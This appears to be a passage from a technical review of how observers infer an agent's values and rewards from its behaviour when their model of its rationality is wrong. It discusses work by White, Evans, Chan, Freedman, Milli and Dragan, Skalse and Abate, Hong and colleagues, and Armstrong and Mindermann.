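White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, studied maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the data most probable, in cases where no parameters make the model true. The estimate still converges to a definite limit, which statisticians call a pseudo-true value, but this may not be the quantity the researcher wanted. As a Stanford statistics lecture explains, the average log-probability of an observation under any candidate set of parameters equals a constant minus the candidate's divergence from the true distribution. With enough data, the candidate with the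 smallest divergence therefore makes the data more probable than any other candidate does.

The same is true of Bayesian observers. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits Berk with showing in 1966 that the posterior concentrates on the candidates with the smallest divergence. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extends the result to models that no finite list of parameters can describe. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) adds that the limit may not be meaningful, especially when the data contain outliers, because this measure of divergence is very sensitive to them.

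The limit also depends on which situations the observer watches. Suppose the agent sometimes chooses between the two goods with no wait for either, and then takes the better one 88% of the time. If one in ten of the observed choices involves no wait, an observer who pools all the choices and ignores delay estimates the second good's worth at 0.73. If half do, the estimate is 1.19. The observer correctly infers which good the agent prefers only if more than a third of the choices involve no wait, even though the agent's utility is the same throughout.

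In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2024) find that, among the priors they study, a Bayesian who knows that the model may be wrong is justified in acting on the pseudo-true value only if they believe that the model's error is negligible. Seemingly small changes to the prior remove that justification. They consider the belief implausible in many economic applications, and it seems no more plausible for models of human choice.

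Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, consider a system that learns a reward function from people's comparisons while using an imperfect model to estimate facts it can't observe, such as a user's beliefs. Their error bound includes a sampling term that vanishes as comparisons accumulate and a separate term for the imperfect model, which more comparisons do not reduce.

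Some wrong assumptions do little harm. An observer who assumes the wrong beta for a maximum-causal-entropy agent misjudges the strength of its preferences but not their order. Villin and colleagues can therefore extend their guarantee to experts who are more or less random than the observer thinks, as long as the rescaled rewards stay within the range the observer allows. Mistakes about the structure of the agent's reasoning are more harmful, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes that even very mild ones can produce very large errors.

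### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues showed in 2015 how a few choices can mislead an observer who ignores temptation. In their example, an agent eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. An observer who assumes random errors concludes that the agent prefers doughnuts and that the café visit was one of those errors. But on the way to the café, the agent took the same detour as Beth around a doughnut shop, which suggests that it was avoiding temptation.

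Their model allows for this explanation by giving each meal one reward on arrival and another a step later. A doughnut can then tempt a hyperbolic discounter and still be worth less overall than a meal at the café. Despite the two visits to the doughnut shop, the model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. This probability rises when the observer initially thinks it less likely that the agent is very erratic.

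Evans and colleagues asked 50 people about the same three episodes, and 54% (±7 points) said that the agent preferred the café. This shows that many people don't simply count choices, but an even split is within the margin of error. The closeness of 54% to 0.59 is also weaker support than it looks, because 54% is a share of people and 0.59 is a degree of belief. If every participant had been 59% sure of the café, all of them would have chosen it.

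The agent's false beliefs cause a different error, in which the observer attaches the value to the wrong object. If the long route leads towards the closed noodle shop, an observer who assumes the agent knew about the closure will miss what may be a strong taste for noodles. If the agent did know, the walk provides no evidence about whether the agent likes noodles.

People seem to consider such explanations readily. In one experiment, 120 participants knew that the agent was well informed and had seen it go to the café twice. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of its next trip. In another, 71 participants without this background wrote their own explanations. They mentioned ignorance and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the model ranked these explanations similarly. Temptation ranks lower because it fits the route only within a narrow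 range of utilities.

These experiments compared the model with human judgement because the fictional agent had no utilities to check against. Evans and colleagues called for a better standard. Later, Sid Reddy and colleagues (2018) inferred people's mistaken beliefs about the effects of their actions, and Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan (2022) built models of systematic suboptimality.

### Looking too near or too far ahead

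Real people's utilities are unknown, so in 2021 Chan and colleagues simulated people whose rewards they had chosen. They scored each inference by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the posterior gives to the true reward function. In the running example, an even prior has a log loss of 0.69. If the observer wrongly assumes that the agent is patient, the log loss after thirty choices is typically about 22.8, so the observer would have done better to keep the prior.

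Chan and colleagues simulated agents who were too optimistic, agents who overestimated their control over chance events, agents who cared mainly about the best moment of an experience rather than its total, and agents with one of several kinds of short-sightedness. In 20 random environments with 64 possible reward functions, they compared an observer who knew the agent's bias with one who assumed the agent was Boltzmann-rational with a beta of 10. The wrong assumption distorted the inferred values far more than the biases did when the observer knew about them.

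When the observer had the right model and enough data, almost every type of bias made behaviour more informative, at some strength, than perfect rationality did. The exception was a distorted sensitivity to gains and losses. A simulated driver who wants to merge into another lane shows why a known bias can help. The driver has one of four reward functions, which differ in how much the driver cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars under all four. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead leaves the road to overtake if they care enough about speed.

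| Driver's planning horizon | Share of the observer's uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| 3 steps | 50% |
| 5 steps | 41% |
| 7 steps | 0.3% |

Chan and colleagues suggest that people might learn to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. That would help only if the robot had the right model of their short-sightedness, and the idea was not tested with human participants.

*GRAIL* (2026) found a similar benefit from knowing the habits of a simulated agent, which always took a favourite route among several equally short ones. An observer who had learnt these habits from ten demonstrations per goal could tell two goals apart even when route length alone left both equally plausible. However, those demonstrations were labelled with their goals, and an observer trying to discover what someone values usually has no such labels.

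Even an inexact model of an agent's bias may improve the observer's inferences. In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, an observer who knew the type of bias but misjudged its strength did better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did an observer who mistook a fixed planning horizon for steep discounting, or the reverse. But the observer needed a precise model of the bias to infer more from a biased agent than from a rational one.

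The opposite mistake is to underestimate the agent's foresight. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses what happens when people judge a step by its long-run prospects but the observer takes their judgement to reflect immediate reward. Even with unlimited data, the reward the observer learns for each state equals the state's long-run value plus a constant. This is not harmless potential shaping, because the observer has replaced the reward with the value without compensating for the change at the next step.

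In the paper's example, an agent waits in a starting state until it has a chance to enter a middle state. The middle state gives a reward of −1 and leads to a prize, after which the agent returns to the start. Suppose the chance comes once in ten steps on average and the prize is worth 10. The best policy then gets an average reward of 0.75 per step. The middle state is worth 7.5 more than the starting state because the prize comes next, so an observer who mistakes that value for a reward concludes that being there is good in itself. A machine that optimises the learnt reward stays in the middle state forever and gets a true reward of −1 at every step. With these odds, this happens for any prize above about 1.12.

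### Options that the agent never had

A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright packaging caught her eye, and never notices a cheaper packet with more peanuts. An observer who thinks she compared the two will infer that she likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. This example comes from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020), which tested such mistakes in simulated grids containing lava and a goal.

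Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who chose the best path from one set of options and a robot that assumed the choice came from a different set. They measured how much the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the real options. A negative loss means that the mistake happened to help.

| How the robot's assumed options differed from the real ones | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Some real options missing, best option in both sets | 0.04 |
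| Extra options added, best option in both sets | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some added, best option in both sets | −0.001 |
| Extra options added, including the best one | 0.23 |
| Some missing and some added, including the best one | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes did not change what the robot did. The high average in the last row came from a few cases with very high regret, the worst nearly 25. In these cases, the person had only bad paths to choose from and took the least bad, which was long and crossed a lot of lava. The robot overlooked the even worse paths the person could have taken and wrongly assumed that shorter paths with less lava were available. It therefore concluded that the person liked both lava and long paths, when in fact the person disliked both.

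Freedman and colleagues also prove that a mistake about the person's options does no harm on average if the person would make the same choice from the real set and the assumed set, and the two sets are equally likely to be swapped. This is why the numbers in the first two rows cancel. Real mistakes may not be balanced in this way. The researchers simulated a person who took "goal" to mean the end of the journey and so never considered a path that avoided the lava by stopping elsewhere. The robot assumed that the person had rejected this path, and its regret was 0.67.

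They suggest that a robot should err on the side of assuming too many options. If the robot includes everything the person could have done, it also includes the worse alternatives that make the choice understandable. The fourth row of the table shows that this precaution still has a drawback when the person has overlooked the best option.

### Demonstrators who are teaching

People often act differently when they know that someone is learning from them. Suppose a robot is learning whether it may walk on the grass, and starts out treating yes and no as equally likely. If the grass is allowed, a person who is just walking somewhere uses the grass and the pavement equally often, but a person who is teaching always uses the grass, to show the robot that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

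When the robot sees someone on the pavement, it should put the probability that the grass is allowed at 1/3 if it assumes the person is an ordinary walker, and at zero if it assumes the person is a teacher. If it mistakes an ordinary walker for a teacher, then half the time when the grass is allowed, it will become certain that the grass is forbidden. The opposite mistake only makes its conclusions weaker than they could be.

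Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that this asymmetry holds whenever the person and the robot share the same goal. They call the ordinary walker's behaviour literal, and a literal robot is one that responds as well as possible to such behaviour. With a literal person, the literal robot does at least as well as any other robot. With a person who is teaching it, the literal robot does at least as well as it does with a literal person, by the definition of teaching. So a robot that wrongly assumes literal behaviour does at least as well as one that wrongly assumes teaching.

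They then tested the claim on demonstrations that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people in 2016. The participants moved through grids where tiles of each colour were either safe or dangerous. Some earned points only for their own moves, while others also earned the points scored by a learner who would watch them. As the theorem predicts, wrongly assuming that people were teaching was worse than wrongly assuming that they were acting literally.

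But the literal robot also did slightly, though not significantly, better with people who were trying to teach. This was partly because people varied. The teaching model described only 70% of the teaching group better than the literal model did. In simulations with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. That drop was too small to fully explain the result with real people, so they must have departed from the teaching model in other ways too.

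### Agents who are still learning

Most of these studies assume that the person's policy stays the same during the observation. Suppose instead that the patient agent of H2 at first believes the later good is worth nothing, and learns its true value of 2 after twenty choices. If an observer ignores this learning, their log-odds for H1 rise by about 30 over those twenty choices, and it takes about twenty more choices to bring the odds back to even.

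*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, by Karim Abdel Sadek, Mark Bedaywi, Rhys Gould and Stuart Russell, examines what an observer can infer about an agent's values when the observer knows that the agent is learning. The paper considers two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner may explore in any way, as long as its average loss compared with the best policy shrinks towards zero. A Boltzmann learner chooses noisily according to its current estimates, which approach the true values.

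| What the observer wants to recover | From a no-regret learner | From a Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Possible | Open |
| The choice probabilities of a Boltzmann agent with the true values | Impossible | Open |
| How the values of all actions compare | Impossible | Possible |

For a no-regret learner, the observer can predict that the last action taken is the best one. In a repeated choice with rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is then at most 1 more than the learner's. The observer can't infer anything more detailed in general, because a learner that always takes the same action may value the others just as much or not at all.

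With a Boltzmann learner, the observer counts how often each action occurs and takes logarithms to recover the differences in value. If the learner's average error falls as one over the square root of the number of choices, the observer's does too, apart from a logarithmic factor. This guarantee holds only after the learner has tried every action, and it weakens if some actions remain very rare. It also requires the observer to know beta.

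The open entries concern specific bounds that the paper conjectures, which do not include this penalty for rare actions. In a repeated choice, a weaker guarantee for the best action already follows, since an observer with accurate values for all the actions can identify a nearly best one. The paper's Boltzmann learner eventually works out the exact value of every available action, so the paper does not cover learners with limited reasoning.

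### Signs of a wrong model

The clearest sign of a mistake about the agent is an action that the observer thought impossible. Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot revert to a safe default when this happens. An observer who models the agent as a Boltzmann planner will rarely see such an action, because the model assigns some probability to every option on the observer's list.

Poor predictions can also reveal the problem. In the running example, an observer who is sure of H1 expects about 26 choices of the good now in the next thirty, but the agent makes about 21. If the agent were patient and H1 were true, a count that low would occur less than 1% of the time. Bayes' rule does not detect this mismatch on its own because it only compares H1 with H2, so the observer has to check the winning hypothesis against new choices.

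An observer who allows any value for the later good doesn't get even this warning, because a value of 0.6 predicts the agent's choices perfectly until the wait changes. Suppose the agent is a hyperbolic discounter with k of about 2.3, which gives a weight of 0.3 after one step.

| Steps until the later good | How often the agent takes the good now | Inferred worth of the later good |
|---|---|---|
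| 0 | 12% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 78% | 0.35 |
| 3 | 82% | 0.25 |

An estimate that changes this much between contexts cannot be measuring a fixed utility, but the changes alone don't show which assumption is wrong. A patient agent would produce the same numbers as an impatient one if the later good spoiled while it waited. An observer deciding whether to save the good for the agent would need to know whether the agent is impatient or the good spoils.

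White derived formal tests for detecting a wrong model, but these too can detect only errors that affect the fit. Andrews and colleagues explain that data can show that a model is wrong by at least some amount but generally cannot set an upper limit on how wrong it is. They propose confidence intervals that widen as the fit gets worse. These improve on intervals that ignore the misfit, but they would not protect the observer who infers 0.6, because that observer's model fits perfectly.

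Steinhardt and Evans gave the general reason in a 2017 essay. Machine learning is good at predicting what it can observe, but accurate predictions are much weaker evidence that it has inferred hidden quantities correctly. Milli and Dragan construct a case in which the model that predicts better infers worse. A person has one of two goals and can take three actions. Two of the actions each occur under only one goal, so either model can infer the goal from them. The third action could come from either goal.

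Suppose we record nine actions, three by people with the first goal and six by people with the second. An ambiguous action occurs once in the first group and twice in the second. The correct model gives this action a probability of 1/3 under both goals, while the wrong model gives it 1/3 under the first goal and 2/3 under the second. Given the true goals, the nine actions are four times as probable under the correct model. Yet with equal priors on the goals, the correct model assigns the true goals a joint probability of only 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the wrong model.

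The wrong model scores higher because it exaggerates the probability of the ambiguous action, which partly offsets an error in the prior. The prior treats the two goals as equally likely, but the second is twice as common in the record. With priors of 1/3 and 2/3, the correct model scores 0.148 and the wrong one 0.128. An observer can make this comparison only with people whose goals are already known, which is why Milli and Dragan relied on an experiment that had assigned the rewards to its participants.

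## How far a small error in the model can carry

Nobody has an exact model of how people choose, so anyone who infers people's values relies on a model that is at least slightly wrong. If small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred values, every advance in the psychology of choice will improve the inference. Otherwise, an observer could have an excellent model and still be badly wrong about what people want.

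Two theoretical results seem to conflict. Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small mistake about an agent's discount factor can lead to a large error in the inferred rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) that, under certain conditions, the error in the rewards shrinks to zero along with the error in the model of how the agent plans, and they include a wrong discount factor among their examples.

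### Measuring the error in a reward function

The straight-line distance between two reward functions, with their rewards treated as coordinates, can be a misleading measure of how much their preferences differ. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 moves a function a long way without changing any preference. An agent that values one good at 0.001 and another at 0 is very close to an agent with those values swapped, yet the two have opposite preferences.

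Skalse and Abate compare two reward functions using a measure called STARC, short for standardised reward comparison. It first removes from each function everything that potential shaping or next-state redistribution could have added. It then divides what is left by its length, so that scale no longer matters, and takes half the straight-line distance between the two results. The distance ranges from 0, when both functions rank policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders.

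Suppose someone values tea at 2, coffee at 1 and water at 0. An observer who swaps coffee and water is at a distance of 0.5 from the true values, and one who reverses the whole order is at a distance of 1. Swapping tea and coffee also gives 0.5, even though that mistake matters whenever tea is available, while swapping coffee and water matters only when tea has run out.

The measure treats these two mistakes alike because it tracks the worst regret over all comparisons between policies. If the distance is small, switching from any policy to one the inferred function ranks at least as high can lose only a small share of the gap between the best and worst policies. If the distance is large, some such switch loses a large share. Skalse and Abate prove that any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

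### Which mistakes do no harm

Skalse and Abate call an assumed planner robust to a particular true planner if, whatever the agent's real reward function is, every reward function that fits the agent's behaviour under the assumed planner is equivalent to the real one. They also require that the assumed planner can produce the observed behaviour and that it leads to the right answer when it is the true planner. The second requirement excludes planners that lead to the right answer only by coincidence. Two reward functions can count as equivalent if they have the same best policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order.

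An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality is certain to get the whole order right only if the agent is also Boltzmann-rational, with the same discount factor and transition probabilities. The agent's beta can differ from the one the observer assumes, and can even depend on the agent's rewards, as it does when an agent takes more care because more is at stake. But beta must be the same in every state. If someone chooses carefully at work and carelessly at home, the observer may misjudge how much the person cares about each. The same result holds for the maximum-causal-entropy planner.

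Finding the best policy is easier. It is enough that the agent has some chance of taking every action and takes the best one most often. For example, a person who ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water might take tea 50% of the time, water 30% of the time out of habit, and coffee 20% of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will correctly conclude that tea is best, but will serve water instead of coffee when the tea runs out. This condition does not cover maximum-causal-entropy agents, because the action they take most often may not be the best one.

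An observer who assumes that the agent is a perfect optimiser will infer the wrong set of best actions if the agent ever acts suboptimally, because the observer learns only which actions are best. If the observer assumes a noisy planner instead, a wrong value for the noise parameter, beta, distorts only the scale of the rewards, which doesn't affect the order of policies.

Skalse and Abate expect something similar of other noisy planners. Suppose a planner's behaviour changes continuously with the rewards but doesn't depend on their scale. Shrinking any reward function towards zero then leaves the policy unchanged, but by continuity the policy must also approach the one for zero rewards. The planner would therefore behave the same way whatever the rewards were. So a useful continuous planner must respond to scale for at least some reward functions, which makes a harmless kind of error possible.

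These results require exact agreement for every possible reward function, but a model can fail that test and still lead to very little regret. In the running example, if the agent gives the later good a weight of 0.99 and the observer assumes full patience, the observer will misrank the two goods when the later one is worth 1.005, but the regret is only 0.005. A useful theory also has to cover how large the errors can be.

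### Small mistakes with large effects

Even with the right planner, an observer who estimates the agent's policy (its choice probabilities) from a limited number of actions will get it slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that for any planner whose policy changes continuously with the rewards, an arbitrarily small error in the policy can lead the observer to infer a reward function at a distance of 1 from the true one.

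The proof uses agents that are almost indifferent between the two goods. With a beta of 2, an agent that values the immediate good at 0.001 and the later good at 0 chooses the immediate good with probability 0.5005. If the values are swapped, the probability is 0.4995. An observer would need about four million choices to tell these agents apart reliably. Mistaking one agent's values for the other's gives the largest possible STARC error because STARC doesn't depend on scale, but the agent loses at most 0.001 from each wrong choice.

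Skalse and Abate acknowledge that rewards so close to zero are unlikely. But requiring every reward function to have some minimum size doesn't solve the problem, because potential shaping can add large rewards that cancel out and leave the agent almost indifferent. Setting both a minimum and a maximum on the size of the rewards after removing shaping and redistribution would help. For a noisy agent with a known beta, a small enough error in the policy then leads to only a small error in the rewards.

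Mistakes about the environment are more serious, because the proofs do not rely on nearly indifferent agents. If the observer assumes a discount factor that differs at all from the agent's, or transition probabilities that differ in even one state, it cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. These results cover all three standard planners whenever the agent's actions affect where it goes.

In the corridor example, an agent with corridor rewards of 0 and 10 behaves exactly like one with rewards of −270 and 310 if both use a discount factor of 0.9. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.89 must therefore infer the same reward function for both. But at 0.89, only the first agent's rewards make the corridor better than the immediate reward of 6, and no single inferred reward function can be close to both agents' rewards. Skalse and Abate construct pairs of reward functions that are a distance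 of 1 or nearly 1 apart, so any inferred reward function must be about 0.5 or more away from at least one of them.

A rule for choosing among the reward functions that fit can't remove this error. At best, it halves the worst error by picking a function in the middle of the set. Knowing that real agents have modest rewards doesn't help by itself, because whatever the true reward function is, some function far from it also fits the behaviour. The observer has to limit both the agent's possible rewards and the answers the algorithm can return.

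Some limits on the candidate rewards do help. For example, if rewards never depend on an action's result, no two candidates differ by redistribution alone. This removes the particular counterexamples behind the theorem about transition probabilities, but the observer may still be wrong. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can recover the exact order of policies only if the mistake about the environment has the same effect on behaviour as a change of beta.

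### A bound that grows with the error

Hong and colleagues assume that the observer knows the form of the reward function and only has to estimate some parameters, such as the reward for reaching a goal. The observer does this by maximum likelihood, and the error is the squared distance between the estimated and true parameters. They measure how wrong the planner is by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true choice probabilities and the assumed ones.

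The first result is negative and applies to actions that vary continuously, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed planner and any finite record of actions, there is a possible true planner that differs from the assumed one by as little as we like and makes every recorded action the most likely one, yet still leads to an error in the inferred values that is more than half the largest possible.

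In one example, an agent picks a number between 0 and 1. It prefers low numbers if a parameter θ is near 0 and high numbers if θ is near 1. The observer sees it pick exactly 1 and infers that θ is near 1. But when θ is close to 0, the agent is about a billion times more likely than the observer assumes to pick a number in a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is a trillionth wide, such an agent still picks a number in it less than once in a thousand choices, so the observer's model of how the agent chooses is very nearly right. Yet the recorded choice is in that interval, and given how the agent actually chooses, it is evidence that θ is near 0.

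Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the agent's quirk has to coincide with exactly the actions on record. It also requires measuring actions with extreme precision. If the observer rounded them to the nearest hundredth, the two planners would give nearly the same probabilities and lead to the same conclusion.

Their positive result requires strong log-concavity. This means that the log-probability of every action, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least some positive number c. When this holds for both the true and the assumed planner,

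expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The average covers only the states that the agent visits, and the divergence compares the planners only at the true parameters. An observer's mistakes about how the agent would act in other states therefore do not increase the average.

With plenty of data, the observer picks the parameters that maximize the average log-probability. Because of the curvature, the average log-probability at the true parameters is below this maximum by at least c/2 times the squared error. The difference is also at most the divergence, because no parameters of a wrong planner can make the data more probable, on average, than the true planner does. Together, these two limits give the bound. The argument needs log-concavity only for the assumed planner, and the observer can check whether it holds.

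To see how much protection the bound gives in the running example, suppose the later good is worth 2 and the observer considers any value from 0 to 2. The observer assumes the agent is patient and has a beta of 2, which makes c equal to 0.42. In fact, the agent gives the later good less than its full weight.

| Agent's weight for the later good | Divergence | Largest error the bound allows | Actual error |
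|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.22 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 1.10 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 2.06 | 1.4 |

The bound is tight when the planner is nearly right. At a weight of 0.3 it is useless, because it allows an error of 2 or more and no error in this range can exceed 2. The bound also depends on which values the observer considers possible. If the range extends to 4, c falls to about 0.01, because a patient agent would behave almost identically whether the later good were worth 3 or 4. The largest error allowed at a weight of 0.9 then rises from 0.22 to 1.44, although the estimate doesn't change.

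Strong log-concavity can also fail in ordinary problems. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine squares in which moving up from the centre is best if the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. An observer who sees the agent move up can explain the move by either range, and a slight error in the planner could change which one the observer favours.

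For a maximum-causal-entropy planner with the wrong discount factor, they show that the divergence is at most

2 × A × R × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

where A is the number of actions, R is the largest possible reward, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the assumed and true discount factors. The divergence must therefore vanish as the mistake shrinks. For wrong transition probabilities, the bound is 2AR/(1 − γ)² times the largest total difference between the true and believed probabilities of an action's results.

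The formula's limit on divergence is too high to be of much use for patient agents, whose discount factors are close to 1. With five actions and a largest reward of 3, confusing discount factors of 0.50 and 0.49 can produce a divergence of at most about 1.2. Confusing 0.98 and 0.97 raises that limit to about 500.

### Tests on simulated and human players

Hong and colleagues also measured the effect in three 32-square grids, each with a goal worth 3, a nearer stopping place worth 1, and lava. The agent moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. In some runs, it underestimated this risk and headed for the distant goal when the nearer reward was better. In others, it discounted the future too steeply and settled for the nearer reward. The observer knew everything except the value of the goal and assumed the agent was noisy but unbiased.

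In all three grids, small divergences produced small errors in the inferred value. The divergence predicted the error better than the size of the agent's mistake about the world did. A wrong belief about slipping produced much larger errors in one grid than in the others, but it also changed the agent's behaviour more there.

The researchers then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines pushed the craft sideways, while others had not finished learning the game. Again, the error grew with the divergence, but less than proportionally.

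For the test with human data, ten people played a version with simpler controls. They often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, apparently because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate their pooled play and treated it as the true planner. The observer's assumed planner mixed near-perfect play with the imitation. As the share of imitation rose, the error in the inferred position fell.

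This is encouraging, but the assumed planner improved in an unusually convenient way, because each step mixed in more of the correct answer. A better psychological theory might fit some situations more closely and others less. Pooling the players also hid any differences between them. In every experiment the observer had only one number to infer and plenty of data, with exact long-run frequencies in the grids and 10,000 observations for each estimate in the simulated landing games. The theory also excludes sampling error, because it defines the true parameters as those that best fit the record under the true planner. The bound and the experiments therefore do not show how a slightly wrong planner performs when the observer has seen only a few actions.

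### Two answers about the same discount factor

The corridor example also shows how both sets of theorems can be true. The agent's rewards are 0 for entering the corridor and 10 on the second step, and its discount factor is 0.9, so the corridor is worth 9 to it. Its behaviour shows that it values the corridor 3 more than the immediate reward of 6. The observer knows the immediate reward but assumes the wrong discount factor when inferring the corridor's rewards. Suppose the observer later learns the right factor and applies it to the rewards already inferred. The table gives the values the observer might then assign to the corridor. Any value below 6 leads to the wrong choice.

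| Discount factor first assumed | Only the second-step reward unknown | Both rewards unknown, each between −20 and 20 | Both rewards unknown, each between −1,000 and 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 9.1 | 8.9 to 9.2 | −1 to 19 |
| 0.8 | 10.1 | 7.6 to 11 | −91 to 109 |
| 0.5 | 16.2 | 1 to 17 | −391 to 409 |

Hong and colleagues study the case where only one reward is unknown. The behaviour then has a single explanation, and the error shrinks steadily as the assumed discount factor approaches the true one. Skalse and Abate allow rewards of any size, so the corridor could have any value unless the observer assumes a discount factor of exactly 0.9. If both rewards are unknown but no larger than 20, a mistake about the discount factor can do harm only if it is large.

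The number c connects the two theories. In this example, if behaviour can't distinguish two reward functions, the log-probability of every action is constant along the line between them. The curvature in that direction is zero, so no positive c exists and the bound of 2/c doesn't apply. Skalse and Abate find their counterexamples in these flat directions.

An observer whose inferred rewards are very strange can still do well by staying in the same environment and keeping the wrong discount factor. With a factor of 0.89, every candidate in the first row of the table makes the corridor worth 9, because the observer chose the candidates to reproduce the agent's behaviour at that factor. The mistake starts to cause bad decisions when the observer corrects the discount factor or uses the rewards in a new environment.

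Skalse and Abate make three criticisms of the approach of Hong and colleagues: the distance between parameters may have little to do with differences in preferences, the assumption of a single best answer is usually false, and it is unclear when strong log-concavity holds. The second seems the most important, because assuming a single best answer excludes the ambiguity that makes small mistakes dangerous. Hong and colleagues made this assumption deliberately, to separate the effects of a wrong planner from those of ambiguity. Their measure of distance is reasonable when the parameter has a direct meaning, such as the position of a landing pad, but less reasonable when the parameters are thousands of weights in a neural network.

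### Where real observers stand

A robot that knows its task and has only one or two preferences to learn is close to the case Hong and colleagues describe. An observer who wants to know what a person values in general is closer to the case of Skalse and Abate, because many explanations will fit and the true one may not be among those considered. Real people probably don't have hidden rewards hundreds of times larger than anything visible in their behaviour, so the worst case is too pessimistic about very small mistakes. But standard planners are rarely wrong by only 0.01, and moderate mistakes can cause trouble even with modest rewards.

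In 2026, Villin and colleagues combined parts of both approaches. They infer rewards from an expert's behavior in several environments, limiting the size of the rewards and ignoring the directions in which an environment provides no curvature. If the expert departs from the assumed planner, their guarantees still hold with an extra error proportional to how suboptimal the expert is. This resembles the bound of Hong and colleagues, but it applies to the value lost by acting on the inferred rewards, the quantity Skalse and Abate think should be bounded. The observer must still know the transition probabilities in every environment. The expert also acts for a fixed number of steps without discounting, so the result doesn't directly show what happens when the observer assumes the wrong discount factor.

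When the agent is a person, the observer may have the wrong form of discounting, not just the wrong discount factor. Behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, and if they do, every exponential discount factor is wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of agents who discount non-exponentially generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the best policy for them, even when the observer has the right model of how they choose.

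## Inferring values and rationality together

An observer who doesn't trust any existing model of how people choose could try to learn one from the same behaviour that reveals their values. People seem to do something like this with one another. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects to need two weeks, and still misses it. We still believe that the student wanted to finish on time, and we suppose that they misjudged how long the work would take, which is a claim about the student's planning.

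The student's behaviour alone does not rule out other readings. The observer has to infer both the values and the planner from one record of behaviour, and a wrong account of the planner combined with a wrong account of the values can still fit that record.

### An agent that picks the worse option

In the running example, an agent three times chooses a good now, worth 1, over a later good. The later good is worth 0 under H1 and 2 under H2. An observer who assumes the agent is patient and has a beta of 2 gives H1 a probability of 0.998.

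Now suppose the agent is perverse. It is just as patient and reliable, but it aims for the worse option, as if its beta were −2. It would take the good now with probability 0.119 under H1 and 0.881 under H2. The same three choices therefore give H2 a probability of 0.998, which reverses the conclusion.

More varied choices would not help. H2 is H1 with the signs of both values reversed and 2 added to each, so an agent that seeks the lowest value under H2 acts exactly like one that seeks the highest value under H1. An observer who starts out thinking both planners equally likely will keep giving H1 a probability of one half. In general, the probability of H1 can never exceed the observer's prior probability that the agent is not perverse. If the observer gives the perverse planner a prior of 1%, the probability of H1 is 0.988 after three choices and never exceeds 0.99.

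The choices fit the perverse agent as well as the sensible one. Hardly anyone believes in the perverse agent, but only the observer's prior over planners excludes it.

### A planner for every reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove the general result. They assume the observer has perfect knowledge of the environment and the agent's whole policy, and so can learn nothing more by watching. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with a policy π if the planner turns that reward function into that policy, or p(R) = π. Their first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, a compatible planner exists.

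The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function it receives and always produces the observed policy. This planner is compatible with every reward function, so the policy rules out none of them. The other half of the theorem is that any planner that can produce the policy does so for at least one reward function.

The ambiguities in earlier sections arose even when the observer knew the planner, and well-chosen experiments could remove many of them. This one Armstrong and Mindermann consider worse, because watching the agent in more tasks does not necessarily resolve it. They compare it to David Hume's argument that no set of facts about what is the case implies what ought to be. In terms of Bayes' rule, the observer needs the probability of the policy given a reward function, which is

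P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. The expression has no value until the observer supplies P(p), the prior over planners.

A second result applies to an observer who has to act anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann take it from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on machines that receive a corrupted version of their reward. Whatever policy the observer follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have. Under any given reward function, the observer's regret is the distance from its policy up to the best policy. Under the negative of that function, the worst policy becomes the best, so the regret is the distance from the observer's policy down to that worst policy. The two distances add up to the whole range from worst to best, so at least one of them is half the range or more.

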